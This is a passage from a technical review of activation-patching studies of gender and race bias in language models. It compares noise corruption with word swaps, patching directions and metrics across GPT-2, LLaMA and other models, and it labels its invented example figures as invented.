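A pronoun swap tests how the model links a pronoun to a person. Stereotypes influence that link, but the pronoun also has an effect of its own. Vig and colleagues point out that "he" might make "was caring" less likely than "she" does, whatever occupation came before. The total effects are also far smaller than with profession swaps. On average, swapping the profession in GPT-2 small multiplied the odds of the anti-stereotyped pronoun by about 113, while swapping the pronoun raised the odds of the anti-stereotyped ending by 25%. The 25% is based on 87 of 160 sentences,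 because Vig and colleagues dropped those where the effect was weak or reversed. With all 160 included, the increase was about 12%.

Chintam and colleagues help to separate some of these factors because they kept to attention heads in GPT-2 small but returned to replacing a profession with "man" or "woman", using 5,083 prompts. They patched at the last word and found the most influential heads mostly in the final layers, not in the middle. Three methods of selecting heads had five of their top ten in common. They suggest that their heads are in later layers because the dataset changed.

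The kind of patch may also matter. Vig and colleagues copied attention weights, which record how much a head attends to each token. Chintam and colleagues copied the head's output, which also depends on the value vectors at those tokens. Replacing "nurse" with "man" may barely change the attention weights but greatly change the value vectors, so copying only the weights could miss heads that transmit gender.

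The two profession-swap experiments fit a sequence in which gender information is present early at the profession word, and late attention heads then move it to the end of the sentence. Cai and colleagues proposed much the same route from experiments with noise. The agreement is stronger for the late attention heads than for the early layers, where swapping the word guarantees strong effects in the hidden state.

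### Neutral words

A neutral counterfactual such as "person" has no gender by definition, so it should isolate the stereotype better than "man" does. Vig and colleagues tried it with the profession prompts, but also changed the scored answer from "he" or "she" to "they". The total effect in GPT-2 small fell from 112 to 7.5. In GPT-2 medium, the effect of the top neurons was spread far more evenly across the layers than with "man" or "woman". Vig and colleagues conclude that the model has not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

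The effects are probably spread evenly because no small group of neurons in the embedding stands out for this contrast. The spread doesn't mean that the information enters the model evenly at all depths, since the embedding still contains all of it. Another problem, which Vig and colleagues acknowledge, is that "they" is usually plural. After "The accountant said that", the model may predict "they" as the start of a statement about what other people must pay. The replacement word and the scored answer changed together, so either could have caused the weaker and flatter effects.

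Changing the word while keeping the same two answers would be cleaner. *APP* (2025), a paper on speeding up circuit discovery, does this for first names. Its clean prompt is "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't", and its corrupted prompt replaces "So Emily" with "That person". The metric remains the logit difference between "she" and "he". The "So" is there only to give both prompts the same number of tokens.

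*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an analysis of this name task in GPT-2 small. MLP layers mattered more than in another well-studied task, where the model must repeat the right name. The important MLP layers were spread across the early, middle and late parts of the model. Some of the gender information passed through the word "is" before reaching the end of the sentence. A name like Dave indicates a gender by convention, so this circuit handles ordinary inference about gender, not a stereotype.

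Neutral words can introduce differences of their own. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) examined five search models that convert a query and a document into one vector each and score how well the two match. Their data contain 118 queries, with documents in female, male and neutral versions, such as "Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for Women", "for Men" and "for You". Neutral versions tended to score highest and female versions lowest.

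The researchers copied activations from the higher-scoring version of a document into the lower-scoring one. Patching the hidden state at the gendered word had an effect from the embeddings onwards, as it would for any word swap. By patching specific paths between components, they traced the effect to a few attention heads in the last two layers. In four of the five models, the same heads mattered whether the comparison was male with female, male with neutral or female with neutral.

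Chen and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with its average. This generally narrowed the gaps between versions, but not the largest gaps between gendered and neutral ones, which occurred in documents where the neutral word also appeared in the query. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a document containing "partner" scores higher because the words match, whatever the model has learned about gender. When these documents were excluded, the replacement had a more even effect. A component that patching identifies with a neutral swap may therefore respond to the neutral word itself rather than to gender.

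The models also differed in how many layers the gendered word stayed important for. Some take their final vector from a special token at the start of the text. In the one that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, influence moved from the gendered word to that token in the later layers. Others average over all tokens, and in the example from this group, the gendered word remained about equally important in all layers. The layer at which a demographic word loses its influence therefore depends on which tokens the model uses for its final vector, as well as on how it handles gender.

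Chen and colleagues report that MLP layers may also play a part, but leave studying them to later work.

### One job or group for another

When one profession is swapped for another, both prompts contain a job, and only the stereotype attached to each job suggests a gender. Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, applied this swap to LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They put 40 jobs that people associate with men and 15 that people associate with women into sentence frames like those of Vig and colleagues.

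Prakash and Lee took all their patched values from two jobs, "wrestler" and "nanny". For the prompt "The doctor said that", they recorded the MLP outputs at "nanny" in "The nanny said that" and inserted them at "doctor" (noising). They then checked whether the model still preferred "he" to "she".

Replacing the output of a single MLP layer between layers 1 and 6 was often enough to reverse the order of the pronouns in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Replacing the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 5 together reversed it in 75% of prompts for LLaMA-3-8B and 73% for Mistral-7B. LLaMA-2-7B showed fewer reversals in both tests. Strong effects in early layers are inevitable when hidden states are replaced, but not when MLP outputs are, so these results support the early-MLP claim.

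Some of the failures were related to how words are split into tokens. LLaMA splits "entrepreneur" into three tokens, and Prakash and Lee at first patched only the last one. When they paired such words with a job from the other group that had the same number of tokens, such as "librarian", and patched all the tokens, the pronouns reversed for these words too.

To check whether the patch changed anything besides gender, they took 20 reversed prompts for each model and let it continue the sentence with layers 1 to 5 patched. They conclude that the patch keeps the information about the profession while reducing the bias, but their counts support this only partly. The text clearly retained the original job in 75% of cases for LLaMA-2-7B, 55% for Mistral-7B and only 40% for LLaMA-3-8B. Some of the remaining texts were nonsensical or ambiguous, so the job was not necessarily lost in all of them.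 Still, it is hard to say that the patch changed only the gender in LLaMA-3-8B, where it reversed the most pronouns.

Another of their experiments shows what else an early MLP layer can transmit. LLaMA-3-8B tends to complete "Washing the dishes is the duty of the" with words like "wife". Prakash and Lee replaced the layer 1 MLP output at "dishes" with its value from two other sentences:

- From "Washing the road", the likely completions changed from "wife", "kitchen" and "maid" to "residents", "municipality" and "government".
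- From "Washing the car", they changed to "owner", "car", "driver" and "man".

Prakash and Lee infer that layer 1 derives both a "household" feature and a "woman" feature from "dishes". A simpler reading is that this layer passes on most of the model's information about the word, and each swap exposes a different part of that information. The layer would then play the same role for the stereotype as it does for who cleans the roads.

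Later in the model, the effect was more spread out. Patching up to 100 of the most promising attention heads at the positions after the profession reversed no pronouns in any of the three models. Reversing the pronoun in 80% of prompts in LLaMA-3-8B required patching the full attention output of about 15 layers. With the pronoun swap in GPT-2 small, 10 heads were enough to shift the preference, but reversing a preference is a stricter test.

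Patching the MLP layers from 21 upwards at the last word almost never reversed the order of the pronouns either. In LLaMA-3-8B, 93% of prompts kept their original order. Limisiewicz and colleagues, in contrast, had found an influential group of MLP layers at about that depth in an older LLaMA model. Both results can be right, because most prompts already favour the stereotyped pronoun by about layer 20. Later layers could strengthen that preference considerably without being able to reverse it, and a count of reversals would not show this effect.

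Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, swapped the word for a group in prompts that told small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models to answer multiple-choice exam questions as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "white student". For each of ten pairs of identities, they kept the questions that the model got right with the first identity and wrong with the second. They then used denoising, copying activations from the first run into the second.

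In Llama 3.2 1B, MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had consistently larger effects than the others. When Poonia and Jain patched only the position of the identity word, the first MLP layer had almost the same effect as when they patched every position, and the effect faded quickly in later layers. Only MLP layers near the end of the model had more than a negligible direct effect on the answer, so the early layers must work through later components.

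This fits the early-MLP claim and extends the evidence from pronouns to race. But the ten pairs also included words such as "good", "bad", "sharp" and "dumb", and the same layers stood out throughout, so the early MLP layers seem to matter for whichever adjective describes the student. The attention heads were more selective. Several attended more to racial identities than to other kinds of identity, and this difference shrank when Poonia and Jain replaced the MLP output for a racial word with the output for a word like "good".

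The effect under study was also very small. The probability of the right answer was on average only 0.0027 lower for students with negative labels than for those with positive ones, and the racial identities showed no clear pattern matching a stereotype. Because Poonia and Jain selected questions on which the answer changed, many of these were probably questions where two answers had nearly equal probabilities. The patching results explain what changes the answer in such cases, which may differ from what produces a strong stereotype.

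### Gender and race in clinical text

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a different answer, obtained using MLP outputs. The researchers asked models to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. Their main model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, made the patient female in 98% of descriptions for sarcoidosis and 94% for multiple sclerosis. Among real patients in the United States, about 64% of those with sarcoidosis and 76% of those with multiple sclerosis are women.

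They took most of their patches from a separate sentence, "The patient is Male". They copied the MLP output at "Male" into every layer and position of the longer prompt, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of a male patient rose. The effect, averaged over six diseases, was largest at the last token of the disease's name in layer 18, a middle layer.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching that single place made only 23% of patients male for multiple sclerosis and 19% for sarcoidosis, but doubling the inserted value raised both to 100%. In Gemma-2-9B and the larger OLMo-2-32B, the patch changed the gender of most patients without scaling.

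Because the two prompts have almost nothing in common, this experiment tests something different from a word swap. It shows where an inserted "male" signal can override the model's choice, but the association between multiple sclerosis and women could still arise somewhere else. Doubling the activation makes the experiment even less like a word swap, because neither run produced an activation that large.

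Ahsan and colleagues also performed one true swap, with prompts that differed only in the disease. They took the layer 18 output at "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer and inserted it at the last token of the other disease. With scaling, all patients again became male. Only male patients get prostate cancer, so the word implies a gender about as firmly as "man" does. The researchers had fixed the layer in advance, so the test confirms that layer 18 can carry the signal but does not compare it with the early layers.

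The length of the disease names may help explain why the middle layers mattered most. "Multiple sclerosis" spans several tokens, and an MLP layer works on one position at a time, so attention has to combine the tokens' information before any MLP layer can process the whole name. Meng and colleagues also found a peak well above the bottom layers when they used names like "Space Needle". Words like "nurse" and "white" are single tokens, so the first few MLP layers can already process the whole word.

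Race was harder to change than gender. The models overrepresented Asian patients with hepatitis B and Black patients with sarcoidosis, and for each disease Ahsan and colleagues tried to change the patient's race to three other groups. In OLMo-7B-Instruct, patching an early layer (4) or middle layers (18 to 20) had some effect, but patching a single layer changed race less than it had changed gender. Patching several adjacent layers at once worked much better. For sarcoidosis in OLMo-2-32B, it raised the share of patients of the intended race to 76%, from 6% with a single layer. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that the models store race in a more dispersed way than gender. They used the same prompts and models for both, so this comparison is more reliable than one between studies.

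### First names

Researchers usually signal race or gender with names in hiring experiments, because stating either outright would be unrealistic. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked two small models to make university admission and hiring decisions. Each prompt gave an applicant's name and a few qualifications and required a yes or no. In one set of applications, Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

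Nguyen and Tan patched only part of the hidden state. From pairs of applications, they learned a set of directions, the subspace $R$, which ideally contains race and nothing else. For a target application $t$ and a source application $s$ with another name, the patched hidden state is

$$H(t)' = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s)$$

where $P_R$ keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. In Gemma, the subspace has 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. A patch counts as successful if the model decides as it would have done with the source's name and the target's qualifications. Nguyen and Tan balanced the decisions so that guessing would succeed about half the time.

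Patching at the last token of the name succeeded in at most 66% of cases. Patching at the final token of the prompt succeeded in 85% of cases for admissions (layer 10 of 18) and 84% for hiring (layer 12). The paper attributes the lower figure to alignment, since names differ in length and the position that contains the end of one name may contain a different word in the other prompt.

That explanation is plausible, because the name must matter at its own position. If two names have the same number of tokens, replacing all of one name's token embeddings with the other's would succeed every time. The 66% therefore reflects the limits of patching one token, rather than showing that the model first registers race at the end of the prompt. Nguyen and Tan also patched hidden states rather than MLP outputs, so their results don't test the early-MLP claim.

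Matching names by number of tokens keeps the original and altered texts aligned. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses a fixed list of replacements sorted by gender and number of tokens, so that a text about "Ron Masak", an actor, becomes one about "Amy Willinsky", an actress. The pronouns and other gendered words change along with the name, since otherwise the text would still refer to Amy as "he". Patching one word at a time then shows which of these cues the model uses.

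Names with the same number of tokens can still affect a model differently. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) studied 686 first names in questions about everyday social situations, where the name should not affect the answer. For each name, they recorded which words in a wrong answer tended to mislead the model. These error patterns differed between racial groups even when gender and the number of tokens were the same. They also differed by length within a single group, for instance between one-token and three-token names of Black women. The differences were clearest in BERT and weaker in GPT-2.

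An and Rudinger also found that single-token names are disproportionately White and male, because those names are more common in the text from which tokenizers are built. An experimenter who uses only single-token names therefore gets an unusual sample of Black and Asian names, limited to the most common ones. An experimenter who allows longer names has to match the number of tokens across groups, and which names match depends on the model. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in GPT-2. Frequency, age and social class would still differ from pair to pair. Averaging over many pairs can cancel out such differences only if they don't vary systematically with race. Frequency does vary with race, so averaging won't remove its effect.

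## Noise and word swaps compared on the same task

Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise and word swaps on the same prompts, with the same patches and metrics. This separates the effect of the corruption from everything else that varies between the bias studies. However, the models are small, with at most six billion parameters, and the prompts are about facts, names and sums, not stereotypes.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

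Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal numbers of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". For the word swap, each prompt served as the corrupted version of its partner. For the noise, they followed Meng and colleagues' method and added noise only to the subject's tokens. In both cases they used denoising, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token.

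With noise, the effect had a clear peak near layer 16 of 48. With swaps, the peak barely stood out on any of the metrics. In repeats that patched other numbers of adjacent layers, the noise peak was always two to five times as high as the swap peak. GPT-2 large showed a similar contrast.

Some of the gap in height may come from normalisation, which divides each effect by the total effect. In the clean runs, the logit difference between the right answer and the partner's answer averaged 6.85. Every pair runs in both directions, so the average after a swap must be −6.85, and the total effect is 13.7. If noise merely left the model with no preference between the two answers, its total effect would be about 6.85. A group of layers that moved the logit difference by 2 would then score 0.29 with noise and 0.15 with a swap. Normalisation can't explain everything, though, because halving every score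 doesn't flatten a peak, and the gap also appeared in probabilities, which Zhang and Nanda did not normalise.

The two corruptions may also trace different information, in which case neither map is wrong. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both famous buildings, so an MLP layer that registers "landmark" has much the same output when one name is swapped for the other, and restoring it changes little. Noise hides even the fact that the subject is a building, so restoring the layer brings back everything it contributes about the subject and has a larger effect.

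Swaps sometimes give a sharper peak than noise. When GPT-J did arithmetic, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp for addition and subtraction, while the two methods nearly matched for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda worry that noise could produce illusory or overly inflated results, but they say explicitly that they don't consider the noise results to be either. So we can't just discount noise-based bias traces by a fixed factor.

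The contrast is different again in models that process images as well as text. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) compared adding noise to an image with swapping it for a similar one, such as a puppy for a goat. Noise highlighted only the last MLP layer, while the swaps highlighted early and middle ones. They take this as evidence against noise, partly because earlier work had found middle layers important, though some of that work, by Meng and colleagues, also used noise.

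### Whether noise disturbs the model itself

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than hide a word. Their main evidence comes from a name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research found attention heads, called name movers, that attend to the correct name from the end of the sentence and copy it into the answer. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

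In clean runs, the name movers' attention to the correct name was 0.58. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, and the heads showed the same attention pattern with the two names exchanged. When Zhang and Nanda instead added noise to the second "John", the heads' attention was split between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

That split alone doesn't show that anything is broken. If noise obscures who is giving the book, the model can't determine who receives it, and dividing attention between the two names is reasonable. Zhang and Nanda's next experiment gives stronger evidence of a problem. They restored the outputs of the S-inhibition heads to their clean values, which should steer the name movers away from the giver's name. After a swap, this brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery. After noise, it reached only 0.49,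 and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. Presumably the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes.

On ordinary prompts, one head in the first layer helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice, but under noise it scored as harmful on two of the three metrics. This head reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. The bias studies report their main finding in early layers, so a distortion that is strongest there is particularly concerning.

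Adding noise of three standard deviations to an embedding produces a vector that the model never received in training. If the embedding's entries average about zero, the vector becomes about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as long. Its cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, drops to about $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$.

Newer models can even tell when noise has been added to their activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight open models two sentences, added noise to the activations of one, and asked which they had perturbed. Once the noise was strong enough, every model chose correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. This held at noise levels where the models still answered simple questions about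 the sentences almost perfectly. The noise therefore adds a signal as well as removing information. Fornasiere and colleagues added it to the outputs of attention and MLP layers, not to the embeddings, so their result supports Zhang and Nanda's suspicion without testing it directly.

### Word swaps can leave the normal range too

After a word swap, the corrupted run processes an ordinary sentence, but patching then mixes activations from two different runs. When an experimenter inserts the MLP output from "nurse" at the word "man", the resulting hidden state combines information from both words, and perhaps no sentence would produce it.

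Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a simple version of this. Suppose all natural activations lie within a disc of radius $r$, with one activation at the right-hand edge and another at the top. A patch that takes its first coordinate from the right-hand activation and its second from the top one lands $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc, although both sources were natural. Patching individual neurons, as Vig and colleagues did, mixes coordinates in the same way.

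Leaving the normal range is harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem if the unusual part activates a pathway that the model never uses on real text, because the patch can then produce the expected answer through that pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether patches rely on abnormal activity, using a gender task with prompts like "The king from Paris said that". They patched hidden states in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Whenever a patch switched the pronoun, they forced each later MLP neuron at the final token back into the range it has on normal prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the pronoun preference disappeared. If the loss exceeded the model's typical preference on normal prompts, they counted the patch as relying on abnormal activity. None of the full word-swap patches met this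 criterion.

This is somewhat reassuring about word swaps. Liu and Chen tested their method on models with artificial pathways they had built in. In the gender task, when patches succeeded by the wrong route, the method caught 82% to 94% of those that pushed single neurons out of their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those where each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. They also used words like "king", which are gendered by definition, and did not test noise, so we don't know how noise would have scored on the same check.

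Some researchers instead check that patched activations stay close to normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.99 after patching and noising in Gemma 3, so noise need not disturb activations as much as the three-standard-deviation method does. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a similar figure for gender bias in models that take images and text. But closeness is weak evidence that a patch worked through the model's normal pathway. In Liu and Chen's gender task, patches that succeeded through an artificial pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the normal one.

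### What each baseline measures in a stereotype

Even if noise could hide a word without doing any other damage, noise and swaps would still measure different things. Noise compares a group with no readable group, while a swap compares two groups that each have their own stereotypes. A neutral word gives a third baseline, a person whose group is unspecified.

In the nurse example, the clean logit difference between "she" and "he" was 1.98. That value and the one for "man" below come from Vig and colleagues, and the other values below are invented.

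| What happens to "nurse" | Logit difference in the corrupted run | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes "man" | −2.57 | 4.55 |
| Becomes "plumber" | −2.00 (invented) | 3.98 |
| Becomes "receptionist" | 1.70 (invented) | 0.28 |
| Becomes "person" | −0.40 (invented) | 2.38 |
| Gets noise | −0.30 (invented) | 2.28 |

"Receptionist" leaves almost nothing to trace, even though the model stereotypes both jobs heavily. There is much more to trace with "plumber", but about half of it comes from the stereotype about plumbers.

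Noise works best when no second group makes a fair comparison, as with religions and nationalities. Meng and colleagues also found that their early-layer effects at the subject persisted when they added noise to more tokens, so the result doesn't depend on their original choice of tokens. However, this test would not reveal a distortion common to all forms of noise.

Another problem with noise is that it can hide more than the social group. Adding it to "nurse" may also hide the fact that the word refers to a person. The strength of the noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with only slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can recover the right answer despite the corruption. They wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used the method much recently, but *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of how irrelevant context misleads language models, still used noise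 of three standard deviations, as did Yahia and colleagues in 2026.

**A swap** suits questions about unequal treatment, such as whether a model judges two applicants differently because of their names. It cancels out whatever the two words share, including the fact that both refer to people. The drawbacks are that shared stereotypes also cancel out and that the result describes only the pair, not either group alone. Finding pairs also takes work. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how gender bias and factual gender overlap inside models, replaces a subject with a word of the opposite gender and looks for another gendered noun whenever the token counts differ.

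**A neutral word** comes closest to isolating what the model adds for one group, because it keeps the person in the sentence and brings in no second group. But the model can still lean towards one group when the wording is neutral. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B leaned towards "he" whatever the profession, so a total effect measured from "person" leaves out this general lean, which is arguably a bias itself. Neutral wording can also force other changes. Poonia and Jain's default persona was a helpful "assistant", while their demographic personas were "students", so comparing the default with an "Asian student" changes two words at once.

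None of the three baselines shows how much of the effect would follow from any edit at all. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured this for outputs. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, while only paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. This comparison can still detect real bias. When a model had to guess people's occupations from short biographies, gender had a clear effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

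Patching studies could use this control too. Swapping two jobs with the same gender stereotype, or two synonyms, would show how strongly each layer reacts simply to a change of word. Poonia and Jain came close to this, because the ten pairs for which the same early MLP layers stood out included near-synonyms such as "good" and "sharp".

For most questions about bias, swapping comparable words is the better default, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend noise only where no suitable swap exists. But each baseline has a different weakness, so a layer that stands out with several baselines is much better supported than one that stands out with only one. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise using more than one set of corrupted prompts.

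### Why the bias studies can't settle the matter

No published study appears to have run noise and word swaps on the same bias prompts. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes close because its framework allows both. But its gender bias example swaps "she" for "he", and its noise example uses a factual prompt about Steve Jobs.

Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute, because they differ in almost everything else too.

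| Study | Corruption | Direction | What is patched | Metric | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues (professions) | Swap of the profession | Noising | Neurons of the hidden state | Ratio of two probabilities | GPT-2, all sizes |
| Prakash and Lee | Swap of the profession | Noising | One or several MLP layers | Share of prompts where the pronoun reverses | LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B |
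| Cai and colleagues | Noise on every token | Denoising | Ten adjacent layers | Gap between two probabilities, sign dropped | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J |
| Xu and colleagues | Noise on demographic words | Denoising | MLP or attention layers | Gap in average log probability, sign dropped | GPT-2 medium |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | Noise on the profession | Denoising | One MLP layer | Regression coefficient | LLaMA 7B to 65B |

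In this table, both swap studies patch in the noising direction, and all three noise studies patch in the denoising direction. If a swap study and a noise study disagree, we can't tell whether the type of corruption or the patching direction is responsible.

The direction can matter a good deal. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect of a component equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how far the component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model:

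$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{clean} - Y_{denoised} - Y_{noised} + Y_{corrupted}$$

With the figures from the nurse example, two of which are invented, the interaction term is 1.98 − 0.20 − 1.10 − 2.57 = −1.89. This equals the noising effect (0.88) minus the denoising effect (2.77). Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each effect on gender-bias prompts from Vig and colleagues, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.603. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural.

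Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the maximum possible interaction grows with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations. Adding noise of three standard deviations moves each entry of an embedding by about $3\sigma$, while swapping in an unrelated word's embedding moves it by about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, less than half as far. The choice of direction may therefore matter even more in the noise studies than in the swap studies. This is a guess, because they did not test noise and the difference in distance at the embedding may not carry over to later layers.

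The choice of which tokens to corrupt is another serious confound. In Zhang and Nanda's name-completion task, corrupting the second "John" with either noise or swaps revealed at most one of the three name-mover heads. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three in five of the six combinations of corruption and metric. The position of the corruption mattered more than its type for finding these heads. Cai and colleagues added noise to every token, while all the other studies in the table changed only the demographic word.

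However, an experiment without noise also supports the early-MLP claim. Prakash and Lee reversed pronouns by patching early MLP outputs between two ordinary sentences. Their result doesn't show whether noise exaggerates the effect or moves it to different layers.

A direct test would take little compute. An experimenter could use single-token professions in the frame "The ___ said that" and patch one MLP layer at a time at the profession, in both directions, with the logit difference as the metric. They would repeat this for each corruption, either adding noise to the profession or replacing it with a gendered noun, a job with the opposite stereotype, a job with the same stereotype, or "person". If the early layers had unusually large effects with noise but not with "person" or the job with the opposite stereotype, the noise would be the likely cause. If the effects were just as large between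 two jobs with the same stereotype, the layers would be processing the word in general, and it would be a mistake to call them the source of gender bias.

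## How the choice of metric changes the result

Any comparison of noise and word swaps also needs a metric, which turns the model's output into the number in each cell of a patching map. The bias studies have used at least seven metrics. The same patch can have effects of very different sizes, or even opposite signs, under two metrics, so two maps can differ even when the models behave alike.

### One swap under five metrics

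The probabilities that Vig and colleagues report for the nurse prompt make the differences easy to see. The table scores the two unpatched runs.

| Metric | Formula | "The nurse said that" | "The man said that" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $P(she)$ | 0.224 | 0.024 | −0.200 |
| Probability difference | $P(she) - P(he)$ | 0.193 | −0.291 | −0.484 |
| Absolute difference | $\lvert P(she) - P(he) \rvert$ | 0.193 | 0.291 | +0.098 |
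| Probability ratio | $P(he) / P(she)$ | 0.14 | 13.1 | about 95-fold |
| Logit difference | $\ln(P(she)/P(he))$ | 1.98 | −2.57 | −4.55 |

Replacing "nurse" with "man" reverses the model's preference from "she" to "he". The signed difference and the logit difference therefore change sign, and the ratio crosses one. The probability of "she" falls, but that does not show whether "he" took its place. The absolute difference rises because the model favours "he" after "man" by more than it favours "she" after "nurse", so the swap counts as an increase in bias under this metric.

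Cai and colleagues used the absolute difference. This distorts their results less than it would with a word swap, since noise should shrink the gap rather than reverse it. But if the model defaults to "he" when it has no information about the person, noise on "nurse" could move the signed gap from 0.19 to, say, −0.10. The absolute difference would then change by only 0.09, although the true change is 0.29.

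Both versions of the probability difference also mix two quantities. If $S$ is the probability that the next word is either "she" or "he", and $LD$ is the logit difference, then

$$P(she) - P(he) = S \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{LD}{2}\right), \qquad S = P(she) + P(he)$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. For the nurse prompt, $S$ is 0.255 and the gap is 0.193. A patch that made both pronouns twice as likely would double the gap to 0.386 without changing the balance between them. The probability difference therefore gives a higher score to components that only help the model predict a pronoun. This matters most for Cai and colleagues, whose noise also covers the cue for a pronoun. Dividing each probability by $S$ before taking the difference removes the problem, and Vig and colleagues include such a normalised difference among their alternatives.

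### Ratios and their averages

The main metric of Vig and colleagues is the ratio $y$ of the anti-stereotyped pronoun's probability to that of the stereotyped one. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio:

$$TE = \frac{y_{man}}{y_{nurse}} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

Without rounding the two ratios first, the total effect is 93.8. They divide by the original ratio because it varies so much between prompts. The total effect is exp(s) − 1, where s is the shift in the logit difference towards the anti-stereotyped pronoun, so equal increases in s raise the ratio by larger and larger amounts.

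If a swap shifts the logit difference by 1, 3 and 5 on three prompts, the total effects are 1.7, 19.1 and 147.4. The third prompt contributes 88% of the average total effect, but 56% of the average shift in logit difference. An average of ratios can therefore mostly reflect a few extreme prompts.

Real prompts vary enough for this to matter. When Vig and colleagues put "man" into each of their 17 sentence frames, "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as likely as "she", depending only on the frame. The professions differ too. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 129 for one group of jobs and 15 for the other. On a log scale these averages correspond to shifts of about 4.9 and 2.8, so a more than eightfold difference becomes less than twofold. (The higher figure carries the label "female", but the labels may be the wrong way round. The overall average of 112 is much closer to 129, and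 most jobs in the dataset are ones associated with men.)

Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons in GPT-2 small combine synergistically, because the effects of patching each neuron separately added up to 4.0, while patching all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. The ratio also affects this conclusion, because contributions that add in logits multiply in a ratio. Ten components that each shift the logit difference by 0.455 would score 0.58 each when patched separately, for a total of 5.8, but 93.8 when patched together, even with no interaction between them.

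Converting the reported figures to logits removes most of the gap between the sum of the separate effects and the joint effect. For a very small effect, the ratio score is almost the same as the shift in logits, so the separate effects sum to roughly 4.0 logits. The joint effect of 112.3 converts to ln(113.3), or 4.7 logits. In GPT-2 XL, the same conversion gives 2.9 and 5.4, a larger difference that could reflect real synergy. These conversions are only approximate because the reported figures are averages.

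The location of the effects seems to depend less on the metric. Vig and colleagues repeated selected analyses with three alternatives:

- the normalised difference described above;
- the total variation distance, which for two answers is the absolute change in the normalised probability of either one;
- the relative $\ell_\infty$ distance, the logarithm of the largest factor by which either normalised probability changed.

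They found the results "quite robust". Effects were less concentrated in absolute terms, but the same components still stood out relative to the others. The ranking of models changed in one case. On Winogender, the smallest GPT-2 had the weakest total effect of five models when measured by the ratio, but a stronger effect than two larger models when measured by the total variation distance.

This is good evidence that the ratio did not create the main patterns. It is more informative about the attention heads than about the early layers, where swapping one word always produces strong effects under any sensible metric. None of the alternative metrics was the unnormalised absolute difference that Cai and colleagues used.

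### Equal pushes with unequal scores

Each layer adds to the hidden state, and the logits are close to a linear function of the final state, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it cannot easily do the same to a probability. The amount a probability changes depends on its starting value.

If "she" and "he" were the only possible answers, the probability of "she" would be

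$$P(she) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-LD}}$$

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The table shows what one extra unit of logit difference does at three starting points.

| Logit difference | Probability of "she" | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| −2.57 to −1.57 | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.10 |
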